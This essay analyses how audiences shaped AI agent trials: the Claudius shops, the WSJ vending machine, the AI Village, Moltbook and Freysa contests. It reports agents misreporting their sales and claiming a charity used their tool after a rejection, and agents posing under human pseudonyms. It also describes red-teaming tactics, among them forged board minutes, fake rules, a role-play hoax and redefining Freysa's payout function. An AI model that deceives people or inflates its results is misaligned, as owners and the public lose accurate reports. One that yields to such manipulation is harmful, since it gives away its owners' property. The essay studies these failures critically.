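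Project Deal also suggests that these employees don't attack every agent they meet. They were still playful. One had his agent bargain in the voice of a down-and-out cowboy, and another told hers to buy itself a present, so it bought 19 ping-pong balls. But Anthropic says it did not make the market especially adversarial, and the design left little to gain from an attack. Participants couldn't talk to the agents once trading had begun, and the loser would have been a colleague, whereas no particular person lost money when someone tricked the office shop. One volunteer told Claude that he wanted the coworkers he would be trading with to think of him as nice and not as a haggler.

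The two groups may have included different people, so this comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that an experiment's set-up can lead similar people to act as probers or as considerate trading partners.

### Anthropic's defence of the pranks

In response to the complaint that the shop's customers were unrepresentative, Anthropic says that the staff were having fun but were also helping to red-team the shop by finding flaws that might cause problems in real deployments. This is a convincing argument about which flaws exist, because one success proves that an attack can work, whatever the attacker's motive. The agents agreed to an illegal onion contract, and they would have been just as ignorant of the law if a sincere customer had proposed it.

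The defence doesn't cover how often such things would happen, or what they would cost. Estimating either would require knowing how many customers elsewhere would try, how long they would persist and what they would risk. The staff also didn't test everything. People who enjoy outwitting a language model may seldom send it a confused complaint about a late parcel. An agent that handled pranksters well could still do badly with an angry customer who has a fair grievance.

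Andon Labs wrote that deploying its machines among people eager to break them was an effective way to crowdsource safety testing, though it might "sacrifice some realism". It judged this the right choice for the time being, but said it might move to less hostile settings if models improved and became aware of their unusual situation. When Anthropic's own employees lost interest in fooling Claudius, however, the company first brought in what it called reinforcements, handing the agent over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal.

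## Journalists invited to break it: the Wall Street Journal vending machine

Joanna Stern, a journalist at the Wall Street Journal, agreed in mid-November 2025 to host Claudius in the paper's newsroom. Most of what the public knows about the three-week trial comes from her article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator bolted to its side and a touch screen. It had no sensors or locks, so Claudius relied on people to report what was on the shelves and on customers to pay honestly. Stern stocked the machine and logged its contents herself. Claudius began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase, according to *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025), a summary of her article on the technology news site Slashdot.

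### Three weeks in the newsroom

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model used in Anthropic's first office trial. At the start, only a handful of Stern's colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius followed its rules strictly. The newsroom then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours trying to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. They exchanged more than 140 messages before it accepted the role and announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing people's identities in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius complied and cut all prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish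 and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported to Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent it had used in its own office. Seymour Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. Long came back with a document purporting to prove that the shop was a company whose legal purpose included fun for the Journal's employees. She also forged board minutes, according to which the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

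Long and Barry got Claudius to give away snacks by feeding it false information about what it was, which rules applied to it or who was in charge. They never had to convince it that a shop should lose money. Fraudsters deceive human employees in much the same way, but an employee can usually check independently whether a board exists, whereas Claudius learned about the newsroom mainly from the people who were trying to fool it.

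### What the journalists stood to gain

Anthropic's own staff had lost interest in attacking the shop, and the company called the newsroom trial a chance to test Claudius in an "adversarial environment we didn't control". It had sought out people who would probe the shop, though they are a nuisance in most trials of this kind.

Journalists are unusually well equipped to break an AI agent like this one. They question people for a living, often reluctant ones, and are used to trying again after a refusal. Reporters at a business newspaper also know what board minutes look like and what a board can do. Stern credited Long with deep knowledge of corporate coups, which few vending machine customers have.

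The journalists also stood to benefit professionally if the machine failed, because a machine that bought a PlayStation made a better article than three weeks of selling crisps at a modest profit would have. Stern hosted the trial, stocked the shelves, could read the agents' private chat and wrote the story. Nothing suggests that she exaggerated, but a journalist writing for the public tends to pick the most entertaining episodes. She did not count the failed attempts to break the machine, so readers cannot work out a success rate from her account.

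The audience also gave people a reason to trick Claudius. The channel was open to the whole group, and Stern described colleagues teasing Claudius and working together to outsmart it. A successful trick made everyone's snacks free, so the person who pulled it off became popular, whereas colleagues who notice someone shoplifting may report it.

The journalists risked almost nothing if an attempt failed. Claudius didn't ban anyone, and because their employer had agreed to the experiment, no one risked dismissal or prosecution for forging minutes. Failed attempts mainly took time. For an ordinary office worker who values an hour at $30, it makes no sense to spend three hours, or $90 worth of time, arguing for a $2 bag of crisps, but for Long those hours were arguably work.

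This comparison has limits, because a thief might also spend three hours on Claudius to get a games console. The thief would then keep the method secret and reuse it, whereas the journalists published theirs. The newsroom was probably far more persistent than ordinary customers, but it may have done less harm than a few determined criminals would.

### From a handful of users to nearly seventy

The agent kept to its rules when it had a handful of users, but began to give things away after the Slack channel was opened to nearly 70. The machine, the model and the newsroom stayed the same, so the change resembles a small natural experiment. It suggests, but does not prove, that the larger number of users caused the agent's collapse.

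Several other things changed as well. More people made more attempts, so at least one was more likely to succeed even if Claudius was no easier to fool each time. Claudius also received more requests at once, had been running for longer, and had a longer message history. The first few users may have differed from the rest, since people who join a trial early often do so to help set it up. Stern did not say who they were or what they tried.

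Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the length of the agent's history contributed to its problems in the newsroom. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. As instructions, conversations and past events fill the window, the model gets worse at keeping track of its goals and rules. Andon Labs had noticed a related problem in its other machines, whose agents sometimes gave customers false information because the correct information no longer fitted in the window. The companies published no test of this possible explanation for the newsroom agent's behaviour.

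If they are right, it isn't clear whether the journalists were to blame. A journalist who exchanges 140 messages with the agent fills its context window much faster than a customer who asks for a sandwich, so probing may do damage partly by lengthening the history. But the history also grows in a shop full of ordinary customers. If length alone weakens the agent, it might stop following its rules there after some months, without anyone having attacked it. The newsroom trial would then have shown in a week a problem that other shops would have later.

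The number of simultaneous requests is another possible explanation. When about 25 journalists at Fortune used Andon Labs' agent Vendo in 2026, it resisted their tricks but lost track of their orders. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson as saying that an agent does very well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred things in parallel. Seventy sincere customers could also overload an agent this way, though the result would more likely be muddled orders than free snacks.

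With one machine and one change in the number of users, the experiment could not separate these causes. That would have taken at least four machines, two serving a handful of people and two serving the full newsroom, with one agent in each pair starting with a clean history and the other with a long one. Even then, the result might have depended on a single person. Long was behind the first free-for-all and the board coup, and Barry was behind the order to stop charging. If Long had been among the first handful of users, Claudius might have given everything away before the channel opened. If she had been on holiday, it might have held out for longer, or someone else might have found another way to persuade it.

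The second version is hard to compare with the first for a similar reason. It had a better model and a supervisor, but it faced people who had practised for a week. Claudius held out for a while and then gave in to a more elaborate trick. The agent may have improved while Long improved faster, or the new agent may have been about as weak as the old one and the journalists needed some time before they tried to trick it.

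Anthropic's own office is another rough comparison, since Claudius was making money there with much the same set-up. The main difference seems to have been that the staff had grown tired of asking for free things, while the journalists had only just started. But the office shop also sold profitable merchandise, and its developers kept adjusting it and stepped in when a trick got out of hand. The contrast is consistent with customers making a large difference, but it can't be used to measure how large.

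### What the trial established, and what the money measures

The trial showed that determined people could talk this agent into giving away its stock, as the journalists did with both versions. A forged document that works for a reporter could also work for a thief, so a company that plans to let a similar agent control its prices should take this risk seriously.

The trial provides almost no information about how often an agent in an ordinary office would be tricked into giving its stock away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful trick leaves everything free for three days before someone repairs the damage. If one trick succeeds each week, the shop gives its stock away on about 43 percent of days, compared with fewer than 1 percent if one succeeds each year. The agent could be identical in both cases. The newsroom was probably near the first figure, but an ordinary office could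 fall almost anywhere between the two, or below both.

The trial also can't show what profit Claudius would make elsewhere. When prices dropped to zero, even journalists who were willing to pay got the goods free, so the records can't show what they would have spent. The sales figures also depended on the honour system, and everyone knew that the shop was a game.

The size of the loss is unclear. Stern gave the figure of more than $1,000 when describing the first version, before the second had started, but Slashdot presented it as the final result. Stern gave no separate figure for the second version, although the newer model's accounts would have been more informative. If "in the red" means the balance was more than $1,000 below zero, Claudius had lost more than $2,000, including its starting money. If it refers to the total loss, Claudius had only used up its starting money. The original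 article's headline, as recorded by the AI Incident Database, put the loss at "hundreds of dollars", which may allow for the returned PlayStation.

The PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, and Stern did not explain how the order got past it. In its own shops, Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay, so it always had to check with a human before buying anything. If the newsroom machine worked the same way, a person saw the order and let it through, presumably because stopping it would have spoiled the test. The loss would then partly reflect how far the organisers wanted the experiment to go, whereas an ordinary owner would have cancelled the order.

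Some failures happened without any trickery. One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there for her. Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, polite customers with a sad story or a reasonable complaint might also get more than a shop can afford. The trial therefore has some value even though its customers were journalists, but it mostly tested how Claudius responds to lies and hardly tested how it responds to ordinary requests for a favour.

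### How the loss became the result

Many headlines reported the loss as if it measured the agent's ability to run a business. Wilkins's Futurism article, *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, opened by asking whether readers still thought AI was ready to revolutionize the economy, and suggested that the experiment might change their minds. But the experiment is weak evidence about the economy, because the people in the newsroom had permission to cheat. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* went on to say that the agent "drove itself to bankruptcy", leaving out the people who did much to cause it. The article itself was more balanced, describing the manipulation and adding that the kiosk in Anthropic's own office had started to make a profit.

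Slashdot's headline was better because it said that people had talked the agent into giving everything away. One Slashdot reader wrote that the company had challenged the journalists to break the box and they had done so. Another said that anyone running a red team would have known the machine would fail, and could only have wondered how and how fast. FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) also assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic has not said what it expected, but its own staff had already been tricking Claudius for months, so it could hardly have expected all the journalists' attempts to fail. If the machine was likely to fail, we learn little from the fact that it did, and more from how the journalists made it fail and how long that took.

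Databases of AI failures also recorded the trial. *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies it as an incident with realised economic harm. An AI wrote the entry, and the OECD warns that it doesn't represent its official views, but it does mention that reporters manipulated the agent. The AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause and marks the event as unintentional. That label is defensible if it describes the agent's intent, but the reporters acted deliberately and at the developer's invitation. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often AI agents lose money in business would count a planned attack as an accident.

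The shorter version of the story persisted in later coverage. When Andon Labs opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco in April 2026, Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* introduced the shop by referring to the earlier failure, though the text below the headline again mentioned the reporters' manipulation. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco, shop run by artificial intelligence* described the newsroom trial as unsuccessful, at least in terms of profit. That is accurate, but profit was the wrong measure for this trial because its organisers had chosen customers who would try to stop the machine from making one.

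### Anthropic's list of repairs

Logan Graham, who leads the team that stress-tests Anthropic's models, told Stern that the journalists were the most eloquent red-teamers he had ever seen. Stern thought the trial was a complete disaster, but Graham treated everything that had broken as something to fix, and expected Claudius or a similar model to make its owners a lot of money one day.

This is a reasonable way to use the results. The forged minutes, for example, suggest that an agent should check claims about its owners through a channel that customers can't write to. This reading is also convenient for Anthropic, since almost any outcome would have supported it. The company could have announced a robust agent if Claudius had resisted the journalists, and it got a list of repairs when Claudius failed. Graham also said that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos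 represented enormous progress. The trial can't confirm that, because both versions ended up giving everything away and no earlier model faced the same crowd.

Graham added that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to the public. Guardrails are the training and filters that stop a model from doing things its developer doesn't want. Anthropic says it added no sophisticated new defences against jailbreaks in either the first or second phase of its shop experiment. The newsroom therefore attacked a fairly exposed agent. A business that used the public model, screened incoming messages and set a minimum price in ordinary software would probably be harder to exploit. How much harder is unknown, because nobody reported running a protected version alongside the exposed one. The choice of customers and the reduced guardrails both made failure more likely,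 and the published results can't separate their effects.

### Whether the machines later made money

Andon Labs has since suggested that vending machines no longer challenge its agents. In August 2025, it had reported that none of them had made a meaningful profit. By April 2026, when it announced its San Francisco shop, it described running vending machines as "too easy for them now", as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. At a Fortune conference in June, Petersson said that vending was among the company's better businesses and that agents do better when the operation is simpler, Lichtenberg reported.

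People have taken such remarks to mean that the machines at AI companies became profitable. Neither the sentence from the announcement nor Petersson's comments gives a profit figure, and "too easy" could refer to the company's simulation as well as to real shops. Anthropic's chart, which shows that money-losing weeks largely disappeared, is firmer evidence, but it covers only Anthropic's own machines and ends in 2025. Andon Labs also has an interest in the claim, since it sells the idea that agents can run companies, although it published its earlier failures.

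On Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers, anonymous readers argued about the "too easy" remark when the shop opened. One asked whether the previous attempt at vending machines had been unprofitable, and another replied that customers at the newspaper had made the agent give its products away. A third pointed to the simulation, in which the newest Claude model turned $500 into more than $10,000 over a simulated year. The sceptics said that simulations often fail to carry over to the real world, and wanted a real example. They were right to ask for one, but the newspaper trial could not settle the matter either, because an agent that loses everything to a reporter with forged minutes might still make money from people who want a drink.

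## Online audiences: the AI Village and Moltbook

Anthropic's staff and the Journal's reporters mostly tried to get something out of Claudius. Viewers of the AI Village, which streams several AI agents' work on a public website, had much less to gain, and many of them helped the agents. Sage, a non-profit with loose ties to the effective altruism movement, has run the Village since April 2025 through its AI Digest project. Effective altruists try to put money and effort where the evidence suggests they will do the most good. Many of them also take a close interest in AI, which made them a natural audience.

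The Village started with four agents, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Each had its own computer, email account and written memory, and they talked in a group chat. The organisers set them one open-ended goal at a time and ran them for about two hours every weekday. Until August 2025, viewers could also write in the agents' chat. Binksmith, who founded AI Digest, recalls in *How the AI Village works* that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. He often stepped into the chat himself.

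### Errands, help and a hoax

Viewers began sending the agents on errands on the first day, 2 April. The agents were supposed to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could, but when a viewer asked o1 to play Wordle, it agreed and guessed "CRADH", according to AI Digest's log. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes other distractions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a version of the arcade game Arkanoid, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave maths lessons in Spanish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly explored the connection between effective altruism (EA) and EA Sports, a video game brand. Most of these viewers probably meant no harm, but every errand used up part of the agents' two-hour working day.

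Viewers both helped and trolled the agents during a contest that began on 26 June. Each agent had to open an online store for merchandise such as T-shirts, and the most profitable store would win. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, viewers solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, for two of the agents on the first day. On 30 June, Claude Opus 4 spent more than 75 minutes, over half of its working day, trying to get past a button that seemed broken, until a viewer explained that its store name was too long. Without that help, the agent might have been stuck for much longer.

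On 27 June, viewers with names like BearSquirrel and POTUS_live flooded the chat with invented market news, claiming that squirrel merchandise was falling, Japanese bears were rising and goldfish would be next. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped its own design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and started on a Japanese bear, as it recounts in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. The hoax shows that the agent accepted business information from strangers without checking it. Its effect on sales is harder to judge, because people who enjoyed the joke may have been the most likely to buy a bear T-shirt.

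AI Digest had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write its logs and warns that they may contain inaccuracies. According to the log of the merchandise contest, Claude Opus 4 got 40 orders and Gemini never managed to list a product. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reports that the organisers checked the store accounts and found 24 orders for Opus and four for Gemini. The log seems to repeat the agents' own mistaken accounts of their results. It's probably more reliable on what viewers wrote in the chat than on the results.

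Viewers also influenced what looked like the agents' characters. Claude Opus 4 spent days proclaiming its evil empire because somebody had suggested that it act as a "dark overlord", and Binksmith eventually asked it to stop. In an earlier season, event venues were not replying to the agents. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith recalled a viewer suggesting that emails signed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked like spam. The agents then decided to use pseudonyms, and o3, a newer OpenAI model, became Olivia Zhao. The agents came up with this deceptive solution themselves, but a viewer had pointed out the problem, so the episode is weaker evidence about how the model behaves when nobody prompts it. Someone who read only the emails would not see the viewer's role and could conclude that o3 had decided to pose as a human on its own.

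Binksmith said in the same interview that there was plenty of mischief, but that the people who stayed and wrote most of the messages were helpful. He gave no counts. If he is right, the share of helpful people in an open chat may grow over time, because pranksters leave sooner than people who want the agents to succeed. Claude Opus 4 also kept a list in its memory of which viewers were helpful and which it shouldn't trust, so it may have been warier of later pranksters.

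### Who bought the merchandise

The four stores took 44 orders worth $979 in under three weeks and made a combined profit of $255. That profit excludes the cost of running the models, which Binksmith put at about $3,000 a month for the whole Village.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the buyers, but the few details available suggest that they came from the project's audience. The first sale Opus reported was for AI Village stickers, which few people would want unless they followed the project. One chat user had bought a size XS T-shirt that they couldn't wear, because the agent offered no other size. An ordinary customer would have gone elsewhere, so the shop made a sale that its mistake should have prevented. Before the contest, the host of The Cognitive Revolution announced that he hoped to make a licensing deal with one of the agents for merchandise based on his show.

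Some buyers may still have been strangers, since Opus published more than 25 promotional articles that anyone could have come across. But a couple of dozen friendly viewers would be enough to account for most of the 44 orders, so the profits can't show whether an AI agent could sell T-shirts to people who had never heard of it.

### Who gave the first $2,000

The charity season raised $1,984, which the organisers and much of the coverage treated as a success for the agents. *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, an appeal the agents posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 May 2025, reports that seventeen supporters had given $1,481 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements and nine had given $503 to Malaria Consortium. The agents had set a target of $7,000.

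AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) says that people watching the agents were the main source of donations. That suggests they gave more than half of the money, though the organisers published no figure. Other donors may have been sympathetic because of the campaign's links to effective altruism. The agents advertised on a forum for effective altruists and sought donations for charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator popular with the movement. Their second donation page, JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, described the campaign as "based on effective altruism principles".

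Some of these donors might have given to the same charities anyway. If someone who planned to give Helen Keller International $100 in May gave it through Claude's page instead, the agents' total rose by $100 but the charity got nothing extra. The $1,984 therefore probably overstates how much extra money the agents brought in, and it is even weaker evidence of how they would do with people who weren't charmed by them.

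Helpers can also inflate an agent's results without giving money. A person who tells an agent why a button doesn't work makes it look more competent in every later step, and this help never appears in the accounts.

### Is finding sympathetic people a skill?

In the next season, the agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park for what AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* calls the first event organised by AI. The agents wrote the interactive story, made the slides and promoted the gathering, but people solved several of their hardest problems. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* says the organisers told the agents to give up their long search for a venue and pick a park. AI Digest's log notes that viewers taught them to paste links instead of typing them from memory. A volunteer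 came to run the event, and free pizzas arrived while the agents were still working out how to order some.

One criticism of the Village is that people from the effective altruism and AI safety communities sometimes acted as its facilitators, which undermined the test. The critics wanted to know whether an agent could make progress by emailing a stranger. Lighthaven, a venue with close ties to these communities, declined to host the event partly for this reason. It thought a gathering there would feel less genuine than one at a mainstream venue, though it also didn't consider the booking a good deal.

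The organisers largely agreed and said they wanted to see what the agents could do without extra help. But they also argued that asking sympathetic people for help is a sensible way to reach a goal. An agent that works this out by itself has shown some understanding of its situation.

This is a good reply when the agent finds the people who help it. A human founder who gets her first customers from among her friends deserves some credit for it. The agents chose San Francisco, which Binksmith considered a good place to attract people to an odd AI event, and they found their volunteer through Twitter and the sign-up list. But viewers in the chat had already come to the agents, and many offered help that nobody had asked for, which a skilled agent and a merely lucky one would both have received.

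Such sympathy may also run out. People came to the park partly because the event was the first of its kind, and 23 people probably wouldn't come to the thousandth.

### What closing the chat changed

The organisers first closed the chat to viewers partway through the merchandise contest, to see which strategies the agents would choose without advice. They reopened it on 16 July 2025 and closed it again in August. According to Binksmith, the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed help to make any progress. Newer ones could act independently, and with the chat closed the organisers could be confident that a strategy was the agents' own.

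Closing the chat made several things measurable, including how long an agent would stay stuck without help. When viewers could send messages, someone usually intervened. In the merchandise contest, Gemini took about eight days to get from opening its store to uploading its T-shirt, mostly because it clicked in the wrong places and blamed the software. The chat was closed for most of this time, and the organisers stepped in on 10 July. Opus, with viewers present, had been stuck for little more than an hour. The two agents had different problems, so the contrast is only an illustration, but it suggests that the audience had been providing a lot of technical support.

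The agents were still open to outside influence after the chat closed. They could browse the web, and people and other agents could email them, though Binksmith says this happened infrequently and the agents often didn't read their mail. The organisers also still sent one to four steering messages in a typical week, sometimes because the agents had drifted far from their goal. This is less help than before, and researchers can account for the organisers' messages because they remain visible in the chat.

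A simple comparison of the months before and after August would mislead because the agents changed at the same time. AI Digest's timeline shows that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 joined on 18 August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed in the autumn, while Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 left. The daily running time also rose from two hours to three in July and to four in October, and the goals changed every week or two.

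AI Digest has released more than a year of the agents' transcripts to researchers, which would allow a better comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the Village both before and after August, so a researcher could count how often each got stuck, and for how long, in weeks when the chat was open and weeks when it was closed. The merchandise contest would be even more useful, since the same four agents pursued the same goal with the chat open and then closed. Even there, the agents' task changed over time, from setting up a store to selling things.

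### People who never chose to take part

Once viewers could no longer write in the chat, the agents' contact with people depended more on whom they chose to approach. Over two weeks in the autumn of 2025, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* found that most of these emails contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses.

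During the same period, the agents pitched a tool for checking benefits eligibility to more than 50 charities, and the timeline records no responses. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, mentions one polite and probably automated rejection, from Heifer International. The agents treated it as an endorsement, and by the end they were telling people that the charity used their tool. Viewers had responded much more warmly to the fundraiser, but the charities' response is weak evidence of how strangers respond to AI agents because many of the emails never reached anyone.

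On 25 December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 emailed six paragraphs of praise to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. The organisers had told the agents to do random acts of kindness, and Claude had decided to thank well-known programmers. It found an address for Pike in the public record of a change to Go's code. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with an obscene attack on the AI industry, and wrote that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

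Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the events from the Village's transcripts. The agent had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, that morning and was looking for a fourth recipient. Willison thought the real problem was that the organisers let agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the messages, and that they had been wrong to worry mainly about errors in earlier emails. He also noted that some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the email carried the name of its model.

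Pike became part of the experiment without visiting a website, joining a chat or walking into a shop. A notice in the email told him that he was dealing with an AI and that the conversation would be public by default, but by then he was already involved. People like him are missing from almost every other case, since those who dislike AI agents rarely volunteer to spend time with them. His anger is therefore some evidence about the general public that the Village's viewers could not provide. But it is one person's reaction, and the public learned of it because it was extreme, whereas it would not have heard about a programmer who simply deleted the email.

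Binksmith replied to Willison that the organisers had changed the agents' instructions to rule out unsolicited emails, and should probably have done so sooner. He added that other people's reactions had been more negative than the organisers would have predicted. Months of contact with an affectionate audience may have contributed to this misjudgement. In mid-2025 he had told The Cognitive Revolution that the comment he heard most often about the Village was how cute the agents were.

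### A rule that favours sympathisers

The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval rule. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the text to the organisers for approval. They approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient, because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents need no approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact other AI agents.

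The rule protects people like Pike and is hard to object to on ethical grounds, but it also makes the agents' contacts less representative. The agents may freely answer people who write to the Village first, who are mostly existing followers. The agents may contact strangers only when the organisers expect it to be welcome. This is a problem for an experimenter who wants to measure how the public responds to AI agents, because the most informative reactions would come from people who have not agreed to take part.

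The agents worked under this rule when the organisers repeated the original charity goal in April 2026, on the Village's first anniversary. The new team included Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, all far more capable than the previous spring's models. They built a 29-page campaign site, made videos and designed two games. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), they raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the earlier total.

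The agents raised about three quarters less money than they had a year earlier. AI Village attributes the fall mainly to the audience, not to the agents getting worse at raising funds. Fewer people were excited to follow along, partly because they could no longer chat with the agents and help them, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty by then.

The donor counts partly support this explanation. The number of donors fell from 26 to 17, and the average gift fell from about $76 to $30. Seventeen donors giving $76 each would have contributed about $1,300, so smaller gifts account for more than half of the shortfall. Donors may have been less enthusiastic, or one or two unusually large gifts may have raised the 2025 average. The count of 26 may also include people who gave on both pages.

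Other things changed besides the audience. The approval process was slow, and on one day a bug lost all the agents' requests. For almost two weeks the agents believed that the record to beat was $232, so they thought they were already winning. The organisers had advised them to choose a widely known charity, and they picked Doctors Without Borders, which may have appealed less to effective altruists than the two earlier charities. The agents also spent much of their effort promoting the campaign to other AI agents. Some of these problems were the agents' fault and others resulted from the rules, and the totals don't show how much of the difference came from them rather than from the loss of a devoted audience.

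The remaining donors still seem to have come largely for the agents. In messages on the donation page, donors called them "precious" and "trailblazers", and one wrote them a poem (*AI Village Turns 1*, 2026). One viewer also acted as an unpaid tester throughout the supposedly autonomous campaign, although the chat was closed. This person told GPT-5.4 that it could set up a YouTube channel, which it had treated as impossible. The viewer also pointed out broken links and complained that the automatic thank-you letters felt dishonest. The agents fixed the problems each time.

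### Agents as an audience

Just before the 2026 fundraiser, the agents had spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they continued to do so during the campaign. By then, AI agents could post to one another on several websites. On one of these, a small blogging platform called ClawPrint, AI Village counted 37 writers and 187,460 comments. Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the comments, so anyone who judged the platform by its comment count would have mistaken it for a busy community.

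People can still affect experiments on sites where agents interact with other agents, because people set up these agents and can tell them what to write. One such site is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide public attention in early 2026. According to AI Digest, Gemini's account there needed a person to verify it with a post on X, and the person who did so later gave money to the Village's fundraiser.

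That kind of verification links an account to a person but doesn't establish who writes its posts. An agent may have composed a post unprompted, or its owner may have dictated every word because a startling post from a machine attracts more attention than the same words from a human. Readers would usually need the owner's prompts to tell the difference, and the site doesn't show them. The number of agent accounts on a network like Moltbook therefore doesn't measure how much of the activity comes from agents acting on their own.

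One gift to the 2026 fundraiser shows the same difficulty. The donor's message came from an instance of Claude Opus 4.6 and "his principal Evan", who had got to know the Village during its week of outside contacts. The message doesn't show whether the agent proposed the gift and Evan agreed to pay, or Evan decided to give and let the agent sign.

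## Prize hunters and volunteer attackers: Freysa and red-teaming contests

In November 2024, 195 people paid for a chance to take money from an AI agent called Freysa, unlike donors to the AI Village's fundraisers, who paid to help AI agents. Freysa controlled a prize in the cryptocurrency ether, and its developers had instructed it never to release the money, whatever anyone wrote. Whoever persuaded it to do so would win the prize. Everyone who wrote to Freysa was therefore a prober rather than an ordinary customer.

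### One success in 482 messages

The first message to Freysa cost $10, and the price rose 0.78 percent with each message. Seventy percent of every fee went into the prize. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), a player known as p0pular.eth won $47,316.05 after 482 messages, by redefining what the agent's function for releasing money did. By then a message cost $444 or $449 (sources differ). Willison distrusts such challenges when they depend on a hidden prompt, but he notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect this agent's standing instructions and source code. Players could therefore study it before they paid.

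One success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2 percent. If every message had the same chance of success and no message affected another, the exact 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.005 to 0.8 percent, with the upper end roughly 150 times the lower. The game stopped at the first success, so the interval covers the rates that are consistent with a first success at message 482. At the upper end, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of the first 481 messages all failing. At the lower end, there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of any success within 482 messages.

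Even this wide interval overstates the precision, because the attempts were not independent. Players could read earlier attempts and avoid what had failed. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's code, the agent also received all the earlier messages. The winner could learn from 481 failures, so the last message probably had a better chance than the first. The 0.2 percent figure is an average over a period in which the attackers were learning, and it wouldn't predict the results of people working alone.

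The fees also influenced who played. At the end, a message cost just under 1 percent of the prize, so for someone who only wanted the money, it was worth sending only if it had more than about a 1 percent chance of success, almost five times the average success rate for the whole game. The fees therefore favored confident players, whether or not their confidence was justified.

This threshold rose far less than the fee, which went from $10 to almost $450, because the prize grew too. The threshold began at about a third of a percent, if SourcePulse is right that the prize started at $3,000, and under the published rules it would have levelled off at about 1.1 percent (0.78 divided by 0.7). Late players needed some confidence and enough money to risk hundreds of dollars on a small chance of winning.

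If the fee rose exactly according to the rules, the players spent a total of about $53,000, which is more than the winner received, and 87 percent of it went on the second half of the messages. Some players may not have been trying to persuade the agent. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, a later article on the game, explains that if time had run out without a winner, the last person to write would generally have received a larger share of the prize than the others, which gave people a reason to send a message regardless of its content.

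For a second game, the developers capped the fee at $20. In answers they passed on to The Block, the agent said the high costs had scared many people off. A player won that game in a similar way and took $12,920. Another player won $20,843 in a third game by getting the agent to say "I love you". The Block gives no message counts for the second game, so its report can't show how the lower price changed the crowd or its success rate.

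### Why almost any agent breaks eventually

People had beaten Freysa in every game so far, as The Block pointed out. With enough attempts, this is hard to avoid. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
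|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

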